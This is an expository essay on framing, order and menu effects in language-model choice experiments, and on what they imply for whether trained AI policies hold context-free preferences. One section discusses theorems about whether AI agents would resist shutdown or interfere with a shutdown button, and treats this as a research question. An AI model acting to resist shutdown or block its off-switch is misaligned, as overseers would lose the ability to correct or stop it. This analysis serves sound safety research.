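# Framing, order and menu effects as evidence against context-free preferences in trained AI policies

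## What a context-free preference is

A context-free preference is a ranking of two outcomes that doesn't depend on how the choice is presented or which other options are available. Economists and philosophers usually build this property into their models of a rational agent, but language models often make choices that violate this property. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to choose between receiving $3,000 and receiving a car. It answered "A" when the money was option A and the car was option B, and "A" again when the two were swapped, so its choice changed from the money to the car.

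When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders, so its choice reversed when the options were swapped. Training may have left the model with no stable, complete ordering of outcomes, so that the letter decides. Another hypothesis, noisy access, is that an ordering exists but the model's choices express it with random or systematic error, in this case because the two options are close in value. Mazeika and colleagues favour a version of this second explanation. GPT-4o took the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they cut it to $1,000. They conclude that the model answers "A" in both orders to express indifference when the question does not allow a tie.

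### Policies, options, menus and frames

A policy is the trained rule that turns what a system observes into an action, or into a probability for each action. For a language model, the observation is the prompt and the action is the text that follows. An option is something the policy can choose, such as receiving the car, and a menu is the set of options on offer in one choice. Adding a motorcycle to a menu of the money and the car makes a different menu. A frame is any feature of the presentation that can vary without changing the options, such as their order, their labels or the wording of the question. Mazeika and colleagues changed the frame but not the menu when they swapped the money and the car.

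A context-free ordering is a single complete and transitive ranking of outcomes that holds in every frame and every menu. A policy can meet some of these conditions and fail others.

### Completeness, transitivity and menu-independence

Completeness requires that for any two options, the agent prefers the first, prefers the second, or is indifferent between them. For example, a shopper's preferences over the jackets on a rail are incomplete if she has no preference between the raincoat and the blazer but doesn't consider them equally good either.

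Transitivity requires that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports a violation in GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. In each dilemma, a runaway car must hit one of two people, and the model chooses which. GPT-OSS 20B mostly sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. A model that followed a single ranking of the three without error would not produce this cycle.

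A preference is menu-independent if adding or removing other options does not change it. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) calls this condition Option Set Independence. It requires that an agent that finds X at least as good as Y when choosing from one set of options also does so when choosing from any other set. Someone who buys the cheaper of two kettles violates the condition if adding a third, more expensive kettle leads them to buy the middle-priced one, because the new option has reversed their ranking of the original two.

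The three conditions are separate, as a few simple agents make plain.

| Agent | Complete? | Transitive? | Menu-independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers red to green, green to blue and blue to red, whatever else is available | Yes | No | Yes |
| Prefers a blazer with a spare button to the same blazer without one, but cannot rank either against a raincoat, on any menu | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prefers the cheaper kettle in every pair, but ranks the middle one first out of three | Yes, within each menu | Yes, within each menu | No |

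The table omits an agent that always takes option A because the formal theory treats a menu as a set, and sets are unordered. An order effect therefore does not strictly violate menu-independence as Thornley states it. It does violate an assumption made before any of the three conditions is stated, that the contents of the menu determine how the agent ranks them. A context-free ordering has to stay the same across changes of frame as well as changes of menu, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

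An agent that lacks a preference between two options may be indifferent or have a preferential gap. An indifferent agent values the options equally, so any improvement to one, however small, makes the agent prefer it. An agent with a preferential gap still has no preference after one option is slightly improved. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) gives the example of a person who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but who prefers mint with chips to plain mint.

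Unlike indifference, a gap violates completeness. A single scale of value also cannot represent the ice-cream case, because pistachio would have to equal both plain mint and something better than plain mint. GPT-4o's answers about the car don't show whether it is indifferent or has a gap. A $7,000 increase might change the choice of either an indifferent agent or one with a moderate gap, so telling them apart requires much smaller increases.

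### How researchers read a choice from a language model

The usual method is the forced choice, a question that permits only the listed options as answers. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to pick an investment portfolio. In one example, the first portfolio has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation (a measure of risk) of 10%, and the second has 12% and 20%. They told the model to reply with only A or B and ended the prompt with "I choose Option", so that the model's next output would be the letter.

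A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Before each token it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns those scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

Here uᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. For two answer letters, A and B, the formula implies that the log-odds gap (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) equals the difference in their scores, divided by τ.

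Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1, and ignore all other tokens. The model answers "A" about 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. Temperature changes how often the model picks the higher-scoring letter, but not which letter scores higher. Random sampling and a framing effect can look alike in a table of results. If someone asks the identical question twice and gets different answers, random sampling may be the whole explanation. If swapping the options changes which one has the higher score, the frame has altered the scores themselves, and more sampling will not remove the effect.

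Buchanan and Foster prove that the softmax rule is mathematically the same as a standard economic model of a noisy chooser, in which each option has a fixed value plus a random term, and the chooser picks the option with the highest total. Economists studying people have to infer the fixed values from behaviour, but researchers can read them directly from the token scores of a language model with public weights. The equivalence is easy to over-interpret, because within any one prompt every token has a score, so the tokens form a complete and transitive ranking whatever training did. The substantive question is whether rankings from different prompts agree.

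For models whose internal scores are public, one pass through the network per prompt is enough. For most commercial models, researchers must ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. Mazeika and colleagues generally asked each prompt ten times at temperature 1. Ten draws give only a coarse measure, since a policy that was exactly 50–50 would give one of the two letters seven or more times in about a third of such batches. Buchanan and Foster used between 20 and 50 draws per question for the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

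Most researchers also counterbalance, which means asking each question in every order and averaging the answers. Suppose, with invented scores, that A outscores B by 3 when the money is listed first and by 1 when the car is listed first. The model will usually answer "A" both times. If the bonus for being labelled A is the same in both orders, that bonus is 2 (half the sum of the two gaps), and the lean towards the money is 1 (half their difference). A model can therefore lean towards one of the options even if it answers "A" in both orders.

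Forced choice can make a policy's preferences look complete when they aren't, because a policy that must answer A or B will produce a ranking even where it has none. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare the value of saving lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, the answers ranked some countries above others. On a five-point scale with a midpoint for "no preference", GPT-4o chose the midpoint for every pair. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 24 models. When questions about stated preferences allowed the answers "equal preference" and "depends", the models gave one or the other between 48.2% and 100% of the time.

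These results show that a complete ranking obtained by forced choice is partly a product of the question. They do not show that the forced answers were meaningless, because a model may have learned that neutrality is the acceptable reply to a question about whose life counts for more, and because "depends" is a different answer from "equal".

### What "prefers" means

None of this assumes that a language model wants anything or has experiences. Thornley uses "preference" as a technical term for a pattern of choice, without claiming that preference in the ordinary sense is only behaviour. Chawla and colleagues mean only that a model behaves as if orderings generated its choices, and they take no position on the mechanism inside.

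Researchers disagree about which pattern of choices counts as a preference. For Buchanan and Foster, a model ranks X above Y if it is more likely to choose X. For Thornley (2025), an agent prefers X only if it would choose X every time, and it lacks a preference if it chooses at random between the two, whatever the odds. A policy that picks X over Y in 80% of draws therefore prefers X by Buchanan and Foster's standard but has no preference by Thornley's.

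Papers also use "completeness" in different senses. Buchanan and Foster's completeness score is the share of probability that a model puts on the permitted letters, which measures whether it answers the question. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.758 because about a quarter of its probability went to other tokens. Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness, with consistent answers across frames, as a sign of completeness. Neither measure can detect a preferential gap, so a high score on either doesn't show whether a model's preferences are complete in the decision theorist's sense.

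### Order, wording and menu effects

A context effect is a change in choice caused by the frame or by the other options on the menu. It can be a full reversal or only a shift in the odds, and there are three kinds:

- An order effect occurs when the same options trade places and the choice changes. Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, found that swapping two options changed the winner in 46.2% of decisive pairs for Claude Sonnet 5 and 18.8% for GPT-5.6-Terra.
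- A wording effect occurs when a question with the same content in different words gets a different answer. When Buchanan and Foster recast their portfolio question as a compact table, their estimate of risk aversion for Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 0.009 to about 0.0002.
- A menu effect occurs when a further option changes the choice between the existing ones. Adding a portfolio that was plainly worse than both others shifted the odds between those two, to some degree, in all twelve of Buchanan and Foster's models.

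### Why it matters for shutdown

The distinction matters in practice because leading theorems about whether advanced AI agents would resist being switched off assume preferences that are the same in every menu. Thornley lists menu-independence first among the conditions of his 2024 theorem linking an agent's preferences about its shutdown button to its attempts to interfere with that button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains that this condition lets one speak of what an agent prefers without naming the menu. Thorstad does not contest the condition himself, but he says that some authors, including the economist Amartya Sen, reject it as a general principle. If a trained policy ranks staying on above shutting down on some menus and below it on others, the theorem as it stands does not apply to that policy, but this does not show that the policy is safe to switch off.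 If the policy has a context-free ordering and its choices express that ordering with error, the assumption may still describe it fairly. Preferential gaps also matter here, because Thornley proposes training agents to have them, so that an agent has no preference between a longer and a shorter run before shutdown.

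## Deciding whether two prompts offer the same choice

A reversal between two prompts counts against a context-free ordering only if both prompts offer the same options. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) retells a story about this problem that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa told in 1957. A restaurant menu lists steak and fish, and a customer orders fish. The waiter then says that frog's legs and fried snails are also available, and the customer switches to steak. He doesn't want frog's legs or snails, but in his experience only good restaurants serve them, and he trusts only a good restaurant to cook a steak.

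The customer's choices violate Chernoff's condition, one of the weakest consistency requirements in the theory of choice. Under this condition, someone who chooses fish over steak from a short menu cannot choose steak from a longer menu that still includes fish. Yet the customer always preferred a well-cooked steak to fish, and fish to a bad steak. The longer menu only changed his estimate of how likely the steak was to be well cooked.

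### Menus as information

Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking beyond the choices to something like the chooser's objectives, values or norms. In one of his examples, a woman accepts an invitation to coffee from a man she met a few hours earlier, but goes home when he adds that they could also smoke marijuana together. In another, a guest takes a pear from a tray of several pears and one apple because it is rude to take the only fruit of its kind, but would have taken an apple if there had been two.

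Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that the woman learns something about the man from the offer of marijuana, and the customer learns something about the kitchen from the frog's legs. The guest, however, learns nothing new about apples from the second apple. He cares about not taking the last of a kind, and nobody can state that concern without mentioning what else is on the tray.

The difference matters for experiments because supplying information separately can remove the customer's reversal but not the polite guest's. If the customer had known from the start that the restaurant was excellent, he would have ordered steak from the short menu, and the frog's legs would not have changed his order. A researcher who suspects that one version of a prompt hints at some fact can therefore state the fact in both versions and see whether the reversal disappears.

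Sen's conclusion is hard to apply to a trained policy, because the experiment is supposed to discover the policy's objectives. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't help much. Mazeika, the first author of *Utility Engineering*, has said that models tend to rationalise their choices afterwards, though he based this on only a few examples.

### Frames that should not matter

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1986) argued that different descriptions of the same problem should lead to the same preference, a principle they called invariance. In one study they discussed, 18% of respondents preferred radiation to surgery for lung cancer when told how many patients survived. When the same outcomes were presented as numbers of deaths, 44% preferred radiation.

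Equivalent descriptions can carry different information, because someone chose which one to use. A surgeon who quotes survival rates may be recommending the operation. *Framing Effects as Violations of Extensionality*, which builds on work by the psychologist Craig McKenzie, argues that framing effects are justified when the speaker's choice of frame conveys something relevant to the decision.

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, formalize the idea by writing a choice problem as a pair (A, f), where A is the menu and f is the frame. A function c(A, f) gives the option chosen. They define a frame as observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but affects the choice anyway, such as the order of candidates on a ballot. They exclude relevant information from the frame. For example, a matchmaker who picks different men for different women is not showing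 a framing effect, because each pairing is a different outcome. The formalism does not specify which information is relevant, so whoever applies it has to decide.

Researchers who record choices but ignore frames can mistake a preference for indifference. One of Salant and Rubinstein's choosers goes through a list and takes the first option whose value exceeds a threshold. Suppose he values a car at 8 and a sum of money at 6, and his threshold is 5. He takes whichever comes first, so an observer who didn't know the order would think him indifferent, although he values the car more.

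That is a reason to be cautious about reading GPT-4o's repeated "A" answers as indifference, as Mazeika and colleagues do. This rule doesn't fit GPT-4o, which took $10,000 even when the car came first. Another of Salant and Rubinstein's rules fits better. Under it, the chooser adds a bonus to the default option's value and takes the default unless another option is worth more than that total. If option A gets the bonus, the label determines the choice whenever the two values are close, even if they aren't equal.

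Averaging over frames can also hide an ordering. Salant and Rubinstein describe someone with a single ranking who picks the best option in a good mood and the worst in a bad mood. From three options he sometimes picks the best and sometimes the worst, but never the middle one. When the middle option is paired with either of the others, he sometimes picks it. A single ranking explains all of these choices only if the observer records his mood.

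### Broome's dilemma

The restaurant customer looks consistent once "steak at a good restaurant" and "steak at an unknown restaurant" count as different options. Philosophers call splitting options in this way reindividuation, and John Broome argued in 1991 that it is hard to know where to stop. Mamou (2018) reconstructs his argument in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. In the argument, a man called Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home.

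Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences form a cycle, but he can defend them. Staying home makes him look like a coward if he turns down mountaineering, but not if he turns down Rome. If these count as two different options, his preferences form a ranking. Staying home when he could have gone to Rome comes first, followed by Rome, mountaineering, and staying home when he could have gone mountaineering.

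If Maurice may always split an outcome this way, so may everyone else, and transitivity no longer rules out any preferences. Bhattacharyya and colleagues reach the same result for menus. If each option's description includes the whole menu it came from, no pattern of choice can violate Chernoff's condition or the stronger requirements, because no option appears on two menus.

The same trick works on prompts. GPT-4o's reversal disappears if we treat "the car, listed first" and "the car, listed second" as different outcomes. But a policy that always answers "A" would then count as consistent too, and the resulting preference ordering would not help predict how either policy will answer the next prompt.

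The alternative is to say which differences can justify a preference. Broome suggests two ways to do this. The first is to treat outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second is to allow outcomes to be described in any detail, but require indifference between them when their differences give no good reason for a preference. Both need a judgement about what is reasonable to care about, which consistency alone can't supply. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* also criticises attempts to rescue the requirements of rationality from counterexamples by redescribing the outcomes.

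The philosopher James Dreier thinks Broome's restrictions are too strong. He would ask whether Maurice cares about turning down a mountain trip to stay at home. If Maurice hasn't noticed the cycle, or doesn't care about the comparison, his preferences are irrational. If he does care, he should be able to say that he would rather stay at home having turned down Rome than go mountaineering, even though he could never face that choice.

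Mamou objects that a sensible person can fail this test. He imagines Mauricette, who has the same cycle of preferences for a different reason. Visiting Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. She has no special view about turning down mountaineering, so she need not give the answer Dreier's test requires.

Dreier's question is still useful for language models because answering it requires evidence that the chooser responds to the alleged difference. If a reversal occurred because the second prompt implied a new fact, the model's choice should change when the prompt states that fact outright or rules it out. If the choice doesn't change, this explanation has little support.

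Thornley's shutdown theorem also depends on a decision about which differences matter. As Thorstad sets it out, the theorem assumes that the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did when it could influence the shutdown button. Without that premise, an agent could value "still running because nobody pressed the button" and "still running because I blocked it" differently.

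### The dispute over the Utility Engineering questions

Mazeika and colleagues gave models pairs of outcomes, such as 600 Christians or 500 Muslims being saved from terminal illness. They presented these as observations about the world and asked which implied state of the world the model preferred. They then calculated exchange rates between lives from the answers. A critic who reran their code objected that models were never told that saving one group meant losing the other. A model could reasonably interpret the prompt as asking which of two pieces of news it would rather hear.

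The critic then stated what would be lost with each choice, so that one option became 600 Christians saved and 500 Muslims dead. GPT-4o's exchange rates moved much closer to equality. One Japanese life was worth about 6.2 American lives under the original wording and about 1.7 under the new wording. The value of one atheist life fell from 5.9 Christian lives to 1.4. The rankings did not change, with Nigeria above Japan and Japan above the United States in both versions.

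The critic took the difference in values between the two wordings as a framing effect, since both meant the same thing on the paper's own interpretation. Mazeika replied that his team had intended the options as news relative to a baseline, and had not designed them to be mutually exclusive. He argued that a prompt saying they are mutually exclusive describes a different situation, so the values need not match.

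That reply defends the ordering but weakens the claim that the numbers measure how much a model values a life. In the critic's example, news that someone in the United States has recovered from malaria implies that someone there caught it, which could mean an outbreak. The same news from Nigeria implies little besides the recovery, so a model could prefer the Nigerian news without valuing Nigerian lives more. Mazeika answered that the actual question did not have that implication, because people die of terminal illness everywhere.

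They also disagreed about the phrase "who would otherwise die". Mazeika's team had added it to check whether differences in healthcare between countries were distorting the answers, and he said the values changed little. He also argued that the phrase made the options clearly exclusive. The critic replied that the released code appeared to produce the published chart from the version without the phrase, and asked why spelling out exclusivity had shrunk the gaps so much if the options were already clearly exclusive.

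The phrase describes what happens to people who are not saved. It strongly suggests, without stating, that only one group can be saved. The critic's version states this, so the two prompts are not logically equivalent. The change in exchange rates is therefore weak evidence against the model having an ordering of outcomes, but good evidence against treating the original numbers as measures of how much the model values a life.

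### Ranking changes by how much they reveal

As a rule of thumb, the less a competent reader could learn from a change to the prompt, the more a reversed choice counts against context-free preferences. Researchers should decide which differences matter before they see the answers, since otherwise they can explain away any reversal by redescribing the options as different.

Researchers also need a baseline from repeating the identical prompt, because a reversal that also appears when the prompt stays the same is not evidence of a framing effect. When one critic repeatedly asked GPT-4o-mini to choose between receiving $30 and saving a life, its probabilities sometimes favored the money by about 60–40 and sometimes favored the life by about 90–10. Mazeika did not see this instability and found a probability of more than 95% for saving the life.

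The following changes run from the least informative to the most:

1. Swapping the order or labels tells the reader almost nothing about the options. People sometimes list the best option first, but the prompt can say that the order is random. A reversal shows that the contents of the menu did not settle the choice by themselves. It is still compatible with an ordering plus a bonus for position, especially if the options are close in value. That explanation needs a much larger bonus if the model's other answers put the two options far apart.

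2. Logically equivalent wording keeps the facts the same but may hint at what the writer thinks. Each version must follow from the other, a test that the rewritten Utility Engineering prompt fails. If a reversal persists after both versions state the suspected hint openly, it counts almost as much as a reversal from swapping the order.

3. A dominated extra option is worse than one of the existing options in every stated respect, so there is no reason to choose it. It can still be informative, as the frog's legs were. Buchanan and Foster stated the return and risk of each portfolio, so adding a worse one revealed little about the others. Adding a rusty car to a menu of money and "a car" could change what the model assumes about the first car. If the prompt describes the options fully, a reversal is direct evidence against menu-independence, which an order effect can't provide.

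4. A changed setting, such as a new role, user or purpose, often changes the outcomes themselves. Bhattacharyya and colleagues mention a diner who chooses cold salad in hot weather and hot soup in cold weather, with no change in taste. A reversal here shows that a ranking measured in one setting does not predict choices in another. That matters to anyone forecasting a model's behaviour, but it is poor evidence that the model has no ordering.

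When answers stay the same, the evidence is instead stronger the more the prompts differ. A ranking that holds across several changes of setting supports the hypothesis that an ordering exists much better than one that holds only when labels are swapped, which is an easy test.

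## What could cause a reversed choice, and what each cause predicts

Suppose a researcher tells a model that the order of two options is random, swaps them, and sees the choice reverse. The swap gave the model no news about the options, so the reversal needs another explanation. There are five main candidates:

- The policy has one ordering, and random error sometimes hides it.
- The policy has one ordering but estimates values poorly, and the rest of the menu serves as a clue to them.
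- The policy has several orderings, and one of them governs any given answer.
- The policy's ordering has gaps, and irrelevant features decide the choice wherever there is a gap.
- The policy has no ordering, and forms a preference only when a question calls for one.

A context-free ordering exists only under the first two causes. Researchers distinguish the causes mainly by using two conditions on how often a policy chooses each option. Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) requires that if a policy chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time, it chooses A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. For example, a policy that chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Regularity requires that adding an option to a menu never raise the probability of choosing an option that was already there.

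### One ordering plus equal noise

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of noisy comparison in 1927, for judgements such as which of two weights is heavier. As Natenzon (2016), in *Preference reversal or limited sampling*, sets it out, each option i has a fixed value μᵢ, and on each occasion the chooser perceives

Xᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ

where εᵢ is a random error with the same spread for every option. The chooser takes the option with the highest X. Duncan Luce's model of 1959 applies the softmax formula to options instead of tokens, with uᵢ as the value of option i.

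If the errors are independent and equally spread, the probability of choosing A over B is F(u_A − u_B), where F is an increasing function of the gap in value. SST follows because the gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. In Luce's model, if A is 1 above B and B is 1 above C, the policy chooses A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time.

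Regularity follows from a different argument. Whenever A beats both B and C, it also beats B, so A cannot be chosen more often from the three than from the pair. This argument assumes only that adding C doesn't change the perceived values of A and B. The errors need not be equal or independent.

Luce's formula also implies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): adding a third option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged. IIA is much easier to break than regularity. Suppose someone torn between $3,000 and a red car takes each half the time. If an otherwise identical blue car is added, they may still take the money half the time and split the rest between the cars. The odds of the money against the red car have gone from 1:1 to 2:1, but no option's share has risen, so regularity still holds. In all twelve of Buchanan and Foster's models, adding a worse portfolio shifted the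 odds between the other two. This is evidence against Luce's formula, but a shift in the odds alone doesn't break regularity.

Equal noise gives the same choice probabilities in both orders, so an order effect requires some added bias. The simplest is a fixed bonus b for the option listed first. If d is A's value minus B's, the policy chooses A with probability F(d + b) when A comes first and F(d − b) when A comes second. The average of the two still rises with d, and if the errors are symmetric, it equals one half when d is zero. Counterbalanced choices from such a policy therefore satisfy strong stochastic transitivity (SST), so a failure of SST in counterbalanced data needs another explanation, such as a bias that varies from pair to pair.

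### Noise that differs between pairs

Equal noise across comparisons is a strong assumption. Suppose a traveller chooses among a trip to Paris, the same trip with a $10 voucher, and a trip to Rome. She takes Paris with the voucher over plain Paris 99% of the time, and plain Paris over Rome 60% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) requires her to take Paris with the voucher over Rome at least 99% of the time, but $10 is unlikely to matter that much. She can rank the three trips consistently and still violate SST, because the two Paris trips are easier to compare with each other than with Rome.

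He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, study models of this kind. The probability of choosing A over B is F((u_A − u_B) / d(A, B)), where d measures how different the two options are. They prove that these models have a single testable implication, moderate transitivity. Roughly, if someone chooses A over B and B over C more often than not, she must choose A over C at least as often as the smaller of those two rates. The traveller therefore needs to choose Paris with the voucher over Rome only about 60% of the time.

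Perception tasks provide some support for this. Natenzon points to tasks such as judging which of two stars has more points, which have a right answer, so the experimenter can count mistakes. For a given difference in value, similar objects are easier to compare.

The traveller fails SST even though she has a single ordering, so a failure of SST doesn't show that a language model lacks one. Chawla and colleagues found such failures in seven open-weight models and concluded that no single ordering with independent, identically distributed noise could explain them. The traveller's case is consistent with that conclusion, because her noise differs between pairs. Chawla and colleagues mention correlated noise and comparison on several dimensions as other sources of intransitivity, but chose to pursue a mixture of orderings.

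### The rest of the menu as a clue

*Random Choice and Learning* (Natenzon, 2019) describes an imperfectly informed chooser that allows for noise in its own perceptions. The chooser starts with an expectation of what options are usually worth, receives a noisy signal about each option on the menu, and picks the option with the highest expected value given all the signals. The signal about C can therefore change its estimate of A. Unlike the customer who learned something about the kitchen from seeing frog's legs on the menu, this chooser may know every fact about the options and still be unsure what they are worth to it.

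For two options i and j, the probability of choosing i is

Φ( √(p/2) · (μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(1 − σᵢⱼ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, p is the precision of the signals and σᵢⱼ is the correlation between their errors. A high correlation makes a pair easy to compare, because the errors largely cancel when the chooser takes the difference.

To see why a third option matters, suppose the chooser knows nothing about A, B and C, so all six rankings are equally likely. It then learns from one reliable comparison that A is better than C. Three rankings remain: B-A-C, A-B-C and A-C-B. A is top in two of them and B in only one, so B is now less likely than A to be the best option, even though the chooser has learned nothing about B directly.

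Natenzon applies the model to an experiment on female túngara frogs by Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan (2015). The frogs chose between recorded male calls by moving towards a loudspeaker. Offered A and B, they chose A 37% of the time. When Lea and Ryan added C, which lost to both A and B in pairs, A's share rose to 55% and B's fell from 63% to 28%. The rise in A's share breaks regularity, and Lea and Ryan described the choices as irrational.

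Natenzon fitted the choices with one set of values in which B is best, A is second and C is last. In the fitted model, A and C are easy to compare, and B is hard to compare with either. The model gives A a 57% share of the three-way choice, while the best-fitting mixture of orderings gives A 48% whether or not C is on offer. A good fit isn't surprising, since Natenzon estimated seven quantities from six independent proportions. He also fitted the models without the data from a further test, in which the frogs were exposed to C but could not choose it. His model predicted that A would get 61% in that test, which matched the result, while the mixture predicted 42%. This prediction is better evidence for his model than the fit is, although it comes from one menu.

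Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, reach a similar result for gambles. In an experiment by the psychologist Douglas Wedell, people chose between an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15, with a third gamble added as a decoy. In one version the decoy was a 78% chance of $10, worse than the $12 gamble in both probability and payoff. In the other it was a 62% chance of $13, worse than the $15 gamble in both. In about 20% of matched pairs, people switched gambles between versions, each time choosing the one that was better than the decoy in both respects.

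The decoy changes how the other gambles rank. With the $10 decoy on the menu, the $12 gamble has the best chance of winning and the second-best prize, while the $15 gamble has the best prize and the worst chance. The $13 decoy gives the $15 gamble the better pair of ranks instead. *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* explains that if all three gambles come from a common environment, a chooser who knew only these ranks could work out which gamble was most likely to be worth the most.

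Howes and colleagues simulated a chooser that combines a noisy calculation of each gamble's value with these comparisons of rank. The chooser never reversed its choice when the calculation had no noise. It reversed more often as the calculation became noisier, and less often as the rank comparisons contained more errors. When its calculations were noisy, it also earned more than a chooser that ignored rank. Their fitted model closely reproduced Wedell's reversal rates, including the lack of an effect when both gambles offered a larger prize than the decoy.

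Even when a prompt states every probability and prize, a language model may weigh them imprecisely. If that imprecision causes the reversals, they should become rarer when the prompt also states the expected values, or when one gamble is clearly worth more. Howes and colleagues note that a larger difference in expected value weakens the effect in people. Under this explanation, the model's choices would depend on the menu even if the values behind them did not.

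### Unfinished comparisons and patchy attention

A chooser with one ordering can break both conditions without estimating anything. Dutta's *Gradual pairwise comparison and stochastic choice* describes someone who makes easy comparisons before difficult ones, may stop before finishing, and then picks at random from the options not yet found inferior. Suppose she ranks A first, C second and B third. She can easily compare C with each of the others, but never finishes comparing A with B. If offered only A and B, she picks each half the time. If C is also offered, she finds that C beats B and A beats C, so she always picks A. Adding C therefore raises A's share from 50% to 100%, which breaks regularity. She also breaks SST, because she always chooses A over C and C over B but chooses A over B only half the time.

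Attention can have a similar effect. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (Li, Tang and Zhang, 2026) models a chooser who has a fixed preference but considers only some of the options, and noticing one option can bring another to mind. The paper's example is a Xiaomi car that resembles a Porsche. Suppose a buyer prefers the Porsche and has an independent 40% chance of noticing each car. If only the Porsche is on offer, she buys it 40% of the time. If the Xiaomi is added and always reminds her of the Porsche, she buys the Porsche whenever she notices either car, which happens 64% of the time.

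Patchy attention can even produce a cycle. Suppose a chooser prefers A to B and B to C, but without reminders notices A only 40% of the time, B 60% and C 90%. From A and B, she picks A 40% of the time and B 36%. From B and C, she picks B 60% and C 36%. From A and C, she picks A 40% and C 54%. She therefore picks A more often than B, B more often than C, and C more often than A, although her preference never changed. It is less obvious that a language model could fail to notice one of two options in a short prompt.

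### Several orderings

A mixture of orderings is a set of internally consistent rankings, one of which determines each answer. The probability of choosing A over B is the combined probability of the rankings that place A above B. Chawla and colleagues think language models are likely to contain such mixtures, because the training text comes from millions of authors with incompatible values and later training combines feedback from many annotators.

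If the mixture's weights are fixed, removing other options cannot reduce A's share, because any ordering that ranks A first in a large menu also ranks it first in a smaller menu that includes A. This property is called regularity.

But SST can fail, and the choices can run in a circle. Suppose the orderings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B each govern a third of the answers. A ranks above B in the first and third orderings, B above C in the first and second, and C above A in the second and third. The policy therefore chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each by 2 to 1, even though each ordering is transitive. Condorcet found the same paradox in voting in the eighteenth century.

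A fixed mixture cannot produce a stronger cycle than that. Its choices must satisfy the triangle inequality for every three options:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

In the example, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. If each step of the cycle won 70% of the time, the left side would be 1.1, and no fixed mixture could produce those choices. With five or fewer options, some mixture fits any choices that satisfy every triangle inequality. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* used this test on people with brain damage, who chose between each pair of five items 15 times.

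Pairwise choices that satisfy moderate transitivity also satisfy the triangle inequality. So with up to five options, some mixture of orderings can reproduce any set of pairwise choices that comes from a single ordering with uneven noise, and those choices alone cannot rule out a mixture. But some mixtures produce cycles, which a single ordering with this kind of noise cannot produce.

Papers use "random utility model" in two senses. Chawla and colleagues mean fixed scores plus independent, identically distributed noise, and say that all random utility models satisfy SST. Natenzon uses the broader sense, common in economics, which covers any fixed probability distribution over orderings. In this broader sense, a random utility model can produce the cycle above, and the mixture that Chawla and colleagues propose as the alternative to a random utility model also counts as one.

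The weights may also depend on the context. One wording might give more weight to an ordering that favours saving the most lives, and another to an ordering that favours protecting the young. Such a mixture can violate SST and regularity, and its choices can reverse when the options are reordered. It can also fit any data, because for each prompt the researcher can weight the orderings that rank each option first to match that option's observed share. This is another form of Broome's problem about redescribing outcomes. The explanation is testable only if the researcher limits the number of orderings and says in advance how the context changes the weights. A change of context that shifts the weights should then shift the answers to many different questions together.

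Regularity also depends on how the orderings combine. In *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026) model a chooser with one fixed ordering for each attribute, such as price or quality, and a fixed level of attention to each. Regularity holds if an option gets credit only for the attributes on which it ranks first and the credits are multiplied. If an option gets credit for its whole rank and the credits are averaged, a decoy can reverse the lead between two other options. For example, suppose first place gets 3 points, second 2 and last 1, with equal attention to both attributes. Wedell's $12 gamble then gets 5 points and the $15 gamble gets 4 when the $10 decoy is present, but they tie without it. A policy that blends its orderings in this way can therefore produce a reversal that is impossible for a policy that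 follows one ordering at a time.

### Gaps that irrelevant features settle

A policy's preferences can be incomplete because it applies several standards, even if each standard ranks all the options. Suppose the policy prefers X to Y only if X is better by every standard. When the standards disagree, it has a preferential gap, and something other than its preferences has to decide a forced choice. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) describe a person who eliminates some options easily, finds the rest hard to compare, and picks among them at random.

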